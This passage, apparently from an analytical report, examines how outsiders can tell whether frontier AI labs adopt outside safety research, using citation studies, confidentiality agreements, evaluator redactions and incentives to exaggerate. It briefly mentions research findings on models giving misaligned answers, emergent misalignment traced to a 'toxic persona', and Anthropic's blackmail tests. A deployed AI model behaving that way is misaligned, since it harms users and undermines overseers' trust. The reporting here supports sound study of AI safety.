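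Similarly, if a lab's own repository contains the code for a paper and that code requires an outside tool, at least one team there has tried the tool. To learn whether the tool also matters for releases, a reader could check whether it appears in the code for several unrelated papers, whether different people keep updating it, and whether a system card reports results in the tool's own categories. Petri has 38 standard scoring categories, some with distinctive names such as "unprompted sycophancy". A system card that reported scores under a dozen of those names would be good evidence that the lab had used Petri or something derived from it, even if the card never mentioned Petri.

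## Do later papers that cite the work show that it was used?

A simple idea such as inoculation prompting leaves little code to search for, but researchers who write about it usually cite the papers that introduced it, and these citations are public and easy to find. A citation from a frontier lab does not prove that the lab uses the work, because researchers also cite papers that they merely know about, disagree with or hope to improve on.

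### What a citation can be for

A paper may cite earlier work to give background, compare results, criticise it, acknowledge a borrowed method or finding, or report that somebody used it in a real system. Only a report of use is direct evidence of uptake.

Several of these appear together in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), which addresses a weakness of inoculation prompting. The instruction that asks for bad behaviour during training is in plain English, so a user can type it later and bring the behaviour back. Africa and Holmes replace the instruction with an invented word that nobody can type, and remove the word before release. In one test on Qwen, an open model, typing the English instruction produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after training with an earlier version of the technique, and 0.1% after training with theirs.

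Before they present their results, they cite Tan's paper in four sentences:

| Job | What the sentence tells the reader |
|---|---|
| Background | Inoculation prompting is a cheap and effective way to learn only the good parts of the data |
| Background | Tan's team and Wichers's team both found that the unwanted trait became weaker |
| Borrowed finding | Meaningless instructions work poorly, so the invented word needs a meaning |
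| Borrowed method | One of the tests uses Tan's dataset of unpopular tastes in art |

The borrowed finding is the best evidence of influence, because it explains why Africa and Holmes designed their method as they did. None of the four sentences describes the work being used outside an experiment.

Another sentence does report that Anthropic used inoculation prompting, in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup protection for Claude Mythos Preview. It cites Anthropic's own documents for this. Because it comes just two sentences after the first credit to Tan, a hurried reader could easily conclude that Anthropic got the method from Tan. But the sentence supports only the claim that Anthropic uses the method, and only second-hand.

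Criticism can also be hard to trace. Africa and Holmes object that users can type the instruction back in, and they cite Dubiński and colleagues, who had demonstrated the problem. A search for criticism that mentions Tan's paper by name would miss this objection.

As an example of comparison, *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) tests inoculation prompting alongside other defences and notes that Tan's team trained its models only on the assistant's side of each conversation. That detail shows a close reading of the paper, which is only an early step towards uptake. A citation can even be evidence against borrowing. Tan and colleagues cite the paper by Wichers's team as "concurrent work", meaning that neither team got the idea from the other's publication.

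None of these citations comes from a frontier lab. A better example of use by one is the original paper on emergent misalignment, which an outside team published in February 2025. About four months later, researchers at OpenAI credited that paper with discovering the effect and extended the work in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They produced the effect with incorrect data from many domains and traced it to patterns inside the model, including one they call a "toxic persona". They also found that a little further training on harmless data could reverse it.

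This is strong evidence that the outside paper influenced research at OpenAI. Staff there ran experiments on the result rather than only discussing it, and they kept the name that the outside team had given it. The toxic-persona signal sometimes revealed that a training procedure was going wrong before ordinary tests did, which would be useful in production, but the experiment doesn't show that OpenAI used the finding on a model it meant to release.

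The other example with lab authors, Wichers's paper, mentions related work only as background. Neither citation reports use in a released model. Two papers are far too few to estimate how often lab authors report use, but they show why a reader should read the citing sentence before counting the citation as evidence of use.

Sorting hundreds of citing sentences by hand would be slow, but a language model could probably do much of it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used GPT-6 Luna to score how papers on AI safety and AI ethics treat the other field. The second level of its four-point scale is for papers that name or cite the other field "in passing" without discussing its positions. A similar scale for lab papers would need a top level for papers that report using the cited work, and someone should check those cases by hand.

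### What citing authors remember

Economists who study innovation have long used patent citations to trace how knowledge spreads, and some have checked whether the inventors knew the work their patents cited. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty (2000), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Patent Citations*, got the idea of writing to inventors from a research manager, who said he couldn't let them talk to his scientists but couldn't stop them from writing to the addresses on the patents.

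The questionnaire sent to each citing inventor covered three earlier patents and presented all of them as cited by the inventor's own patent. Only two were. The third was an uncited placebo from the same technology class and year. The survey received 166 complete or partial replies from citing inventors and another 214 from inventors whose patents had been cited.

Inventors rated their familiarity with 28% of the cited patents at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and just under half at the low end. They gave more than 80% of the placebos the lowest rating, so a citation is some evidence that the inventor knew of the earlier patent. But inventors said they had learned of the earlier invention before or while developing their own in only about 38% of their answers on cited patents. In about a third, they said they learned of it after essentially finishing, and in nearly a third, that they first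 heard of it from the survey. Patent lawyers and examiners had added many of the citations.

Jaffe and colleagues judged that about a quarter of the answers showed a fairly clear flow of knowledge, half showed none, and the rest were uncertain. They concluded that citations are a noisy signal, better suited to comparing whole countries or types of organisation than to judging a single link. Citations are therefore less suited to showing whether one lab used one paper.

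Many references in scientific papers have little influence on the research that cites them, even though no patent examiner adds them. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked researchers how much particular references in their 2015 papers had influenced their research choices. The 9,380 who responded rated 17,154 references from 1 (the paper would have been very similar without it) to 5 (it motivated the entire project). They rated 54% of the references 1 or 2. A reference rated 2 had typically led to an extra sentence or so in the discussion.

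Authors found about 58% of their references before the project or early in it. They found the other 42% later, after they had made many of the main decisions, and these references had less influence on average.

Citations to highly cited papers were more likely to reflect major influence. Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated that a paper with one citation had a 6.2% chance of having had major influence (a rating of 4 or 5) on the paper citing it, compared with 20.6% for a paper with 10,000 citations. Even for very famous papers, then, most citations did not reflect major influence. Fame may affect how carefully people read. Survey respondents who saw papers' citation counts rated the less-cited half lower in quality than respondents who didn't see them. A little-known safety group may therefore struggle to get lab staff to read its paper carefully, however good the paper is.

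*Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance* (2021) draws on a survey in which the most influential references tended to be those whose authors the respondent knew personally. Seeing a talk or getting a colleague's recommendation was also associated with greater influence. This is a reason to give a citation more weight if the lab author had met the outside researcher, though friends may also cite each other out of politeness.

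All of this relies on what authors say influenced them. *Measuring academic influence* (2015) uses the same standard but describes two ways it can fail. Authors may credit a paper that made no difference, or they may overlook a real influence or refuse to admit it, perhaps because of professional jealousy. They still know more about what influenced them than someone who only reads their reference list.

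A cited work can also influence a lab's paper without influencing its products. Suppose that 46% of a lab's citations reflect at least moderate influence, as in the survey, and that one in ten (an invented figure) of the papers influenced in this way leads to a change in how the lab trains or tests its models. Then about five in 100 citations would lead to such a change.

Roach and Cohen looked for systematic errors in citations by matching patents to managers' reports from 676 company research labs. They found that some use left no citations and some citations didn't reflect use. For example, a one standard deviation increase in a lab's share of PhD scientists was associated with 39% more citations to papers and other non-patent documents from public research, but only a 17% rise in the managers' measure of use. Roach and Cohen suggest that PhDs may have learned to cite generously at university.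 Frontier labs employ many people with PhDs, so citations in their papers may also overstate use.

Firms that got ideas for new projects from public research cited about 21% more non-patent documents, but firms that used it to finish existing projects didn't cite significantly more. If AI labs are similar, they will cite papers that inspired a project more often than papers that helped them finish one.

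### How much corporate papers weigh

Citation totals can also mislead about who is using whose work. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025 and came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading US universities. The researchers used a keyword search and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, of which 383 were corporate and 795 academic.

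Each institution got credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got half of the paper and half of its citations. By this count, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the universities. Across all generative AI research, the companies averaged 78 citations per paper and the universities 22.

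These figures count citations that the companies received, so they show that other researchers pay a great deal of attention to corporate papers, but not how much the companies use outside research. To measure that use, one would have to count the citations of outside work in the companies' papers and check what each citation was for. Strauss and colleagues also point out that their totals don't account for originality. They write that in many areas universities establish the basic concepts and companies explore applications and refinements.

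A single missing paper can also change a company's total substantially. The main InstructGPT paper, which has about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors, seems to be missing from the data. Adding it would raise OpenAI's total for all generative AI research, which was 17,709, by nearly three-quarters and strengthen the finding about corporate influence. Strauss and colleagues also deliberately left out system cards, one of the places where a lab might say what it did to a released model.

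### Citations that look better than they are

A lab may appear to be citing outside work when a new employee is citing her own earlier work. David Africa co-authored Tan's paper before he wrote *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* with Cameron Holmes. If Anthropic had hired him in between, the four sentences in the table would have looked like evidence of a lab taking up outside research, although they show a researcher continuing his own. Among inventors who changed firms, such self-citation made up almost half of the increase in citations that followed the move. Excluding any citing paper that shares an author with the original avoids this problem.

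Citations of joint papers are harder to interpret. If the Anthropic employees who advised Wichers's team later cite the team's paper, they already knew the idea, so the citation shows almost nothing about whether the idea spread through the company. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies they studied and universities, but that doesn't show how common joint papers are in safety research, where many joint projects come from fellowships and non-profits. A reviewer should read the acknowledgements as well as the author list, since they can reveal contacts like the one between Tan's team and Samuel Marks.

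The delay between using a method and publishing about it can hide influence or make it appear where there was none. A lab may use a method for months before anyone writes about it, so an early search may find nothing. A lab may also develop a method itself, find a similar outside paper while writing up the results, and cite it out of courtesy. The citation would then wrongly suggest that the paper influenced the work.

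The year in a reference can also be later than the year the work became public. Africa and Holmes cite Tan's paper as a 2026 publication, presumably because a conference or journal accepted it, but it had been online since October 2025. A reader who relied on the 2026 date could conclude that a lab using the method in December 2025 couldn't have learned it from Tan. It is safer to compare the date the outside paper first appeared publicly with the earliest known date of the lab's experiments.

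### When no lab paper cites the work

Labs publish only part of their research, so a missing citation is weak evidence that a lab didn't use something. Suppose a lab writes about a fifth of the outside methods it uses and credits the source in half of those cases. Only 10% of the methods it uses would then get a citation that reports the use. If it never reports using a method that it hasn't used, the absence of such a citation has a likelihood ratio of 0.9. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that the lab used a method should lower that to about 18%. If the lab wrote about every outside method it used, and still credited the source half the time, the reader should go down to 11%. (All of these rates are invented.)

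The search may also be incomplete. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large open database of research, and had to collect them from the company's website. A search of OpenAlex alone would therefore have missed any Anthropic paper that cited the work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that new safety research often appears as preprints and blog posts, which citation databases may cover poorly. They also warn that separate research communities can rediscover each other's ideas without citing them.

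### What a strong citation looks like

A citation is strong evidence of uptake if it names the method, specifies where the lab applied it, and comes from lab authors who had no part in the original work. For example, Anthropic's training staff might write that they had used Tan's inoculation prompting technique on the programming exercises for a named Claude model. Details of what they changed and what they had been doing before would strengthen the evidence, since courtesy citations seldom include them. Anthropic came close to this standard when it credited Souly and colleagues with the distinction that shaped Petri's realism classifier, because it named both the idea and the part of the tool it changed.

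A strong citation can be much better evidence of use than a passing mention. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a lab's papers mention 60% of the outside methods the lab uses, but also 30% of similar methods it doesn't use. A passing mention then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so a reader who thought there was a 20% chance that the lab used a method should raise that to 33%. A strong citation might appear for only 10% of the methods the lab uses, but by mistake for one in 1,000 of the others. That is a ratio of 100, which would take the same reader from 20% to 96%.

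## How do confidentiality and selective disclosure change what outsiders see?

Lab researchers who want to credit an outside method in detail usually need permission to publish. Employee contracts, the company's review of publications, and its agreements with outside evaluators can each keep facts about a lab's work from outsiders. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a fact was withheld for good reasons or bad ones.

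| Layer | What it restricts | What an outsider may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality clause | Staff and former staff describing unpublished work | Nobody at the lab has tried the method |
| Non-disparagement agreement | Criticism of the company, even if true | People who left have no complaints |
| Publication review | Papers and posts by staff | The lab has lost interest in the subject |
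| Agreement with an evaluator | Non-public facts in the evaluator's report | The evaluator found nothing |

The result is often selective disclosure, in which a company releases some true information and withholds other information, shaping the overall impression even if nobody intends to.

### What people may say after they leave

A confidentiality clause can stop a former employee from saying whether her team used a university's method, even when the answer would please everyone involved. A non-disparagement agreement stops her only from saying that the team ignored the method, so it makes the accounts that do appear too favourable.

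In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo was among those who refused. Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Within days the company said it would drop the clause from its standard departure papers and release former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual.

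The secrecy did the most damage to the public record because, until Piper's report, outsiders could not tell whether former employees who said nothing were content or bound by contract to stay silent. The silence of people who left OpenAI before then is therefore very weak evidence.

Hitzig and Robinson both criticised OpenAI under their own names in 2026, as one would expect if the company had kept its word. Their essays don't show what every contract contains, since mutual promises were exempt and people can negotiate their own terms. Confidentiality duties are still normal, and California's SB 53 does little to loosen them for research methods. Someone who leaves a lab today can probably criticise its culture but not describe its training methods, which would be more useful to anyone tracing the use of research.

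### What gets through publication review

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post by a MATS fellow, collects what current and former staff have said about publishing safety work at three labs. The author is confident that frontier labs keep some of their safety research private, but much less confident about why.

Current and former OpenAI employees have given conflicting accounts of how freely the company publishes safety research. Calvin French-Owen, in a July 2025 essay about working there, wrote that most of its safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that most of its research on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) was published. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance on a few projects that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said that approval to publish had become harder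 to get over the years, especially for papers that described a problem without offering a solution. Another former employee remembered the Superalignment team, since disbanded, as mostly free to publish.

French-Owen and Gao could both be right. French-Owen was describing all of OpenAI's safety work, which he said focused on practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm. If, hypothetically, the company published 10 of 80 such projects and 15 of 20 on existential risk, it would have published a quarter of its safety work but three-quarters of its work on existential risk. Temperament may partly explain the difference between Gao and Adler. Gao admitted that he might be unusually good at ignoring pushback and that an average colleague might find it harder.

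For Google DeepMind, the post relies on an April 2025 Financial Times article, which reported a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a new requirement to convince several staff members before publishing. Former researchers said the company had grown wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals.

An embargo like this would delay citations further. If DeepMind staff read an outside paper in October, finished their own experiments in January and then waited six months, their citation would appear in July at the earliest. It isn't clear how many safety papers count as strategic, so they may not all wait this long.

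Two Anthropic researchers gave the author similar accounts of how the company decides what to publish. In late 2023, one said that its policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although it didn't publish everything. About two years later, the other said that researchers were generally very free to publish, but that teams often "do some calculus" to weigh a result's usefulness against the effort of writing it up. Teams would often decide against writing a paper reporting that an outside method worked about as well as its inventors said, because it would matter a great deal to the inventors but to few other people.

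The author thinks most unpublished safety research probably goes unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as lack of time or results too small for a paper. Another is that staff may not bother to write up engineering work that builds heavily on published methods, because it doesn't feel new. Getting an outside method to work on a lab's large model is this kind of work, so the most straightforward cases of uptake may be the least likely to appear in a paper.

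Labs also have good reasons to withhold some results. A working jailbreak could help criminals, and a better way of understanding models might help a rival build more capable ones. Early findings can cause false alarms. Some researchers worry that text about misbehaving AI will end up in training data and teach later models to misbehave.

Strategic reasons for withholding research are more troubling. "Safety hoarding" is a term for keeping important safety research private for commercial gain. A lab might want to be known as the only safe one, or to have a head start if regulation tightens. It might also hide a technique that works but costs too much, to avoid criticism for not using it. That last motive could also lead a lab to stay silent about outside research. It could test a university's safeguard, find that it works, decide not to pay for it and say nothing. The inventor would then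 conclude that nobody had tried it.

There is little direct evidence that AI labs hoard safety knowledge. The post's best parallel is a 2025 interview study by Sandhaus and colleagues, which found that people at self-driving car companies regarded such knowledge as a competitive edge. It may give AI labs less of an edge because, as one commenter pointed out, customers have little reason to choose a supplier for lowering the risk of human extinction when everyone shares that risk whichever supplier they choose. Another commenter thought the press had punished Anthropic for publishing its blackmail tests, which would give labs a reason for secrecy even if they had no plan to hoard.

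The post also lists important safety papers that all three labs chose to publish. Its evidence comes from a few people, some of them anonymous, and one of the Anthropic answers is three years old. This evidence shows that some safety research stays inside the labs, but not how much.

### What evaluators agree to leave out

Outside evaluators sometimes see records that no former employee could publish, but in return they accept limits on what they can reveal. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluator is unusually frank about these limits. Its pilot assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, on these terms:

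- A company could leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information.
- A company could redact or anonymise non-public facts about itself. METR noted this only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- A company could not approve or block the final report. Each one saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to comments.

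METR adds that it needs good working relationships with the companies and that this affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Many careful editors would cut such claims anyway, but METR doesn't mention cutting weak but flattering ones, so the practice probably made the companies look slightly better.

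Silent exit is a bigger problem for outsiders, who know that four companies stayed but not whether a fifth began and left after seeing what METR had found. An earlier type of agreement gave companies even more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review but made no redactions. This is less reassuring about reviews in general than about theirs, because the public sees only the reviews that a company didn't veto.

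In November 2026 METR published a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, including data on training, scores for unreleased models, forecasts and staff interviews. Yet according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers' work. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

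The redactions don't look like an attempt to hide bad news, because METR still published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also said that the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. But outsiders can't check the reasoning. A House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions, and White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not provide the unredacted report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

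Anthropic's August risk report shows how a true sentence can leave the wrong impression. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which a reader could easily have taken to mean a factor of 1.5. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

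A lab could describe outside research in the same way. "We have tested several methods from the academic literature" would be true even if the lab had dropped all of them.

Even a document without redactions can leave out most of the evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it had no specific redactions to comment on. But the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, which Anthropic had only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence.

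### How selection distorts a count

Suppose a lab tries 100 outside safety methods, adopts 20 and drops 80. It publishes something about 12 of the methods it adopted, because they make good stories, and about 8 of those it dropped. An outsider who finds all 20 published cases will count 12 adoptions and conclude that the lab adopts 60% of what it tries, when the true figure is 20%.

The size of the error depends on how much more often the lab publishes its successes:

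**published odds = true odds × (share of adoptions published ÷ share of rejections published)**

The lab published 60% of its adoptions and 10% of its rejections, a ratio of 6. The true odds of adoption are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 6 gives 1.5, which matches the 12 adoptions and 8 rejections that the outsider saw. Someone who knew the ratio could divide by it to recover the true odds, but in practice nobody outside the lab knows it. If the outsider guessed a ratio of 3, she would estimate an adoption rate of 33%, and if she guessed 12, she would estimate 11%.

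The same outsider also misses 8 of the 20 adoptions. A funder who reads the published cases will think the lab is more receptive than it is, and the inventors of those eight methods will think the lab ignored their work.

Secrecy could also make the estimate too low. If the lab treated its best safeguards as trade secrets, it might publish only 2 of its 20 adoptions, along with 16 of its 80 rejections. Adoptions would then make up 11% of published cases (2 of 18), compared with 20% of all cases. Overestimates are probably more common, because few people want to spend a month writing up a method that didn't help. Accounts by people who left in protest are biased towards cases where the lab neglected research, but combining them with company papers cancels the errors only if the two biases are about the same size.

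### What the remedies would reveal

The easiest remedy for redactions is for an evaluator to state whether they mattered, as METR has done several times. METR (2025) compared redacted and unredacted versions of an Anthropic risk report and found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) judged the redactions in a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, against four criteria.

Evaluators' statements about redactions help readers judge whether the hidden evidence would change a conclusion about risk, but they would reveal almost nothing about a lab's use of outside research. Who invented a training method rarely affects how dangerous a model is, so an evaluator could truthfully report no important redactions even if the lab had removed every inventor's name. The statement would have to cover credit explicitly, for example by saying that the lab had removed the names of three outside methods.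 Readers would then know that the lab had used outside research, but not whose.

Auditors could find out much more than the public can. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent experts check labs' safety and security claims using non-public information, including staff interviews and records of training and decisions. They describe four levels of assurance. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

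An auditor with this kind of access could get excellent evidence of where a method came from by comparing the date of a team's first experiment with the date of an outside paper, then reading the messages sent in between. But the proposed audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. They don't cover the origin of a lab's methods, so somebody would have to ask for that and probably pay for it. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors could give the full report to the company's board and publish a shorter or redacted one. The board could then learn that the company relies on a university's method without the university finding out.

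Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, such as sensitive details of computing power and training, so it has begun giving a METR team employee-like access instead. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

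OpenAI announced a pilot with four outside groups in November. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that one of them, Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing the company's internal alignment tests. That review could show whether any of the tests came from outside OpenAI, if Transluce chose to look. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo Research has since said OpenAI narrowed Apollo's part of the work and that Apollo may be unable to reach a finding.

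*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which include a rule that would suit questions about uptake. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's freedom to explain such conditions "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the pilot.

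Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring method came from a university paper. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI confirmed it or if Apollo found supporting evidence, such as a dated design document that cited the paper. Some true accounts would therefore never be published, but those that were would be much better evidence than an anonymous remark, because the company had confirmed them or a document supported them. If OpenAI refused to confirm the account, that would be weak evidence either way, since a cautious lawyer might refuse whether or not it was true.

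Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, doubts that auditing can do as much as people hope. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that safety standards can't rest on opaque judgement. Her objection is less serious for uptake, because "we used this method to train this model" is a far simpler claim than "this model is safe", and an auditor could check it against the training records. It applies more strongly to counterfactual influence, because even an auditor who had read every message would have to guess what the lab would have done without the paper.

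A lab that won't let anyone read its records could still answer yes or no to a narrow question, such as whether it used a certain method in training any released model. A yes would settle that the lab had used the method, but not where the lab got it, how much it mattered or whether the lab still uses it.

Answering only some questions can also give away more than the lab intends. In its confidentiality policy, METR warns staff that it is easy to slip by confirming that METR does not have access to something, which "reveals information by exclusion". Suppose a lab always refuses to comment on methods it uses, but answers "no" for 95% of those it doesn't use and refuses for the other 5%. A refusal is then 20 times as likely if the lab uses the method as if it doesn't, so a reader who had put the chance that the lab uses it at 20% would raise it to 83%. To avoid this, the lab would have to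 decide in advance to answer every question on a list or none of them.

If a lab answered every question honestly, a competitor could ask about 50 methods and learn a good part of how the lab trains its models. One way to avoid this is to disclose only a total. A group of funders could submit 40 methods, and an auditor could report that the lab had used nine of them in released models without saying which. The funders would learn how often the lab uses this kind of research, regardless of what the lab chose to publish. A researcher whose method was on the list wouldn't know whether it was one of the nine, but she could start from a probability of 9 in 40, or about 23%.

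## Who gains from overstating a lab's use of research?

Labs control most of the evidence about their own practice, but claims that a lab used some piece of research often come from the people who did or funded that research. Nearly everyone involved benefits if the claims sound impressive. They may still be true, but we would probably see plenty of them even if labs used little outside research.

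### What each party wants

Many safety organisations depend on donations and compete with the labs for staff. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in *Quick takes*, a set of forum posts, that METR's main constraint was hiring good people, which depended partly on fundraising because AI companies pay so much. In its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November, METR asked for donations and estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. The report also mentioned helping AI companies with their safety policies and quoted Anthropic on a review METR had done. This isn't improper, since a non-profit has to tell donors what it achieved, but if a lab ignored most of its advice, it has little reason to say so.

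Fellowship programmes need applicants as well as money. GovAI, an AI governance research group, runs several such programmes. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) thanks funders by name, mentions graduates who went to Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and reports that applications rose from 9,700 to 18,000 in a year. Applicants will probably prefer a programme that seems close to the labs, though a graduate's job at a lab shows little about whether the lab uses anyone's research.

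Funders want to look as if they chose well. A grant officer who recommended a project will be pleased to report that a frontier lab adopted the result, and neither she nor the researcher gains much by asking for proof. But a funder with hundreds of grants can admit that some failed without much harm to its reputation, and it needs to know which ones to spend better next year.

A lab looks careful when outsiders have tested its models, which helps it with customers, regulators, investors and recruits who worry about safety. OpenAI was fairly open about this in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an account of its work with American and British government testers. It listed greater adoption of AI among the benefits and wrote that outside analysis builds trust in its systems.

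Labs also have reasons to understate their use of outside research. A lab has to keep its own researchers happy, and engineers who spent months making a safeguard work may resent seeing a university get the credit. In the same post, OpenAI said twice that the government work was in addition to other testing, including OpenAI's own.

Researchers may also want to distance themselves from the labs. METR assesses the labs, and readers would trust its assessments less if they thought it was judging its own advice. METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier lab employees, though it does use free access to the companies' models. Barnes had earlier described a looser rule that let individual employees donate within limits, and admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

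Overstatement is probably a more common error in public than understatement, because someone who wants to play down her influence on a lab can say nothing instead of publishing a modest claim.

### When Britain paid for impact

The closest precedent that researchers have studied in detail comes from British universities. The Research Excellence Framework (REF) assesses their research about every seven years, and the results help determine how much public research money each university gets, according to UoD Library's guide to the REF. Impact outside academia counts for 25% of the 2029 assessment, according to the University of Warwick's *Impact Assessment in the Research Excellence Framework*.

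Universities document this impact in case studies of up to 2,200 words. The official guidance, REF 2029 (2025), bases the number on a department's size, so one with 100 full-time researchers submits six. The university picks its strongest examples, which don't have to represent the department's research as a whole. These case studies can show that a department has had some influence, but not how often its research has any.

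Each case study has to explain how the research led to the change. The guidance requires a "distinct and material contribution", meaning that the impact would have been significantly smaller, or wouldn't have happened, without the research. A case study that doesn't meet this requirement gets no grade. The university also lists up to 10 outside sources that could back up its claims, such as published reports or people who benefited. Assessors see these sources only in an audit, and they audit only some of the case studies. A case study can include confidential information that the REF doesn't publish, if the organisation that used the research agrees.

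Reichard, Reed and colleagues (2020), in *Writing impact case studies*, compared 85 high-scoring case studies from the 2014 exercise with 90 low-scoring ones. They judged that 97% of the high-scoring studies and 50% of the low-scoring ones clearly linked the research to the claimed impact. In one weak case, researchers had built a prototype and a major corporation later launched a similar product. The university claimed credit without any evidence that the company had used the prototype. A safety researcher who notices that a lab's practice resembles her paper could easily make the same mistake.

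The assessors evidently spotted many weak claims, since they gave them low marks. They may also have rewarded confident writing. The high-scoring case studies tended to simplify how research led to impact and to express less uncertainty than academic writing usually does. But Reichard (2024) later concluded that the differences in language were too small to show that style had unduly affected the scores.

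### What academics admitted about grant applications

British and Australian funders also asked applicants to predict the impact of research they had not yet done. For *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact* (2017), Chubb and Watermeyer interviewed 50 academics about these predictions. The interviewees worked at two research-intensive institutions and included both applicants and reviewers, according to their article in The Conversation, *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*.

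Many of the academics Chubb and Watermeyer interviewed thought they had to inflate their claims if the impact wasn't obvious, a habit the two called "impact sensationalism". A British professor said of such a claim, "Would I believe it? No. Would it help me get the money? Yes." An Australian professor thought that anyone too ethical to bend the rules would get into trouble with their head of department.

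Chubb and Watermeyer (2016), in *Impact sensationalism*, a blog post about the study, quote a lecturer with a milder view, who considered it imaginative storytelling rather than lying. Ma (2020), in *Works of fiction*, charitably suggests that researchers describe impact statements as fiction because nobody can usually predict what will happen after a project ends.

The interviews show that some senior academics exaggerated and felt they had little choice, but 50 people at two institutions can't show how common this was. Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, said that a few proposals went too far but most were accurate. He had a reason to defend a system he had run, though he had presumably seen many proposals. Chubb and Watermeyer also complained that some headlines had sensationalised their findings.

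In 2020, Britain's main research funder decided to scrap the separate impact sections in its application forms. It conceded in an internal memo, quoted at the start of Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela's *Coherence Front to Back Key to Usable Impact Statements* (2020), that in most cases the information had not helped it make better funding decisions.

### How far this carries over to AI

A grant application for AI safety research probably contains the same kind of hopeful paragraph about labs adopting the results, and it deserves about as much weight. A progress report is more like a REF case study, because it describes what has supposedly already happened. A lab or a former employee could contradict it, so inventing a success would be risky. But no national panel grades a safety group's annual report, and the group doesn't have to list outside sources that an auditor could contact.

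Chubb and Watermeyer found that the temptation to exaggerate was greatest in subjects with no obvious application, such as theoretical physics and literary theory. If AI safety is similar, a group that tests models before launch has less need to do so than one that works on abstract theories of how intelligent agents behave.

Rewarding researchers for influence can distort their work even when everyone is honest. The RSE's *Rethinking Policy Impact literature review* (2022), from Scotland's national academy, sets out several views of how research affects policy. On two of them, research has an impact largely because it suits interests that policymakers already have, so rewarding impact can favour political fit over good research. Similarly, a safety group that wants to report many adoptions may come to favour proposals that require little money or effort from labs, or that support decisions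 the labs have already made.

### Who confirms the claims

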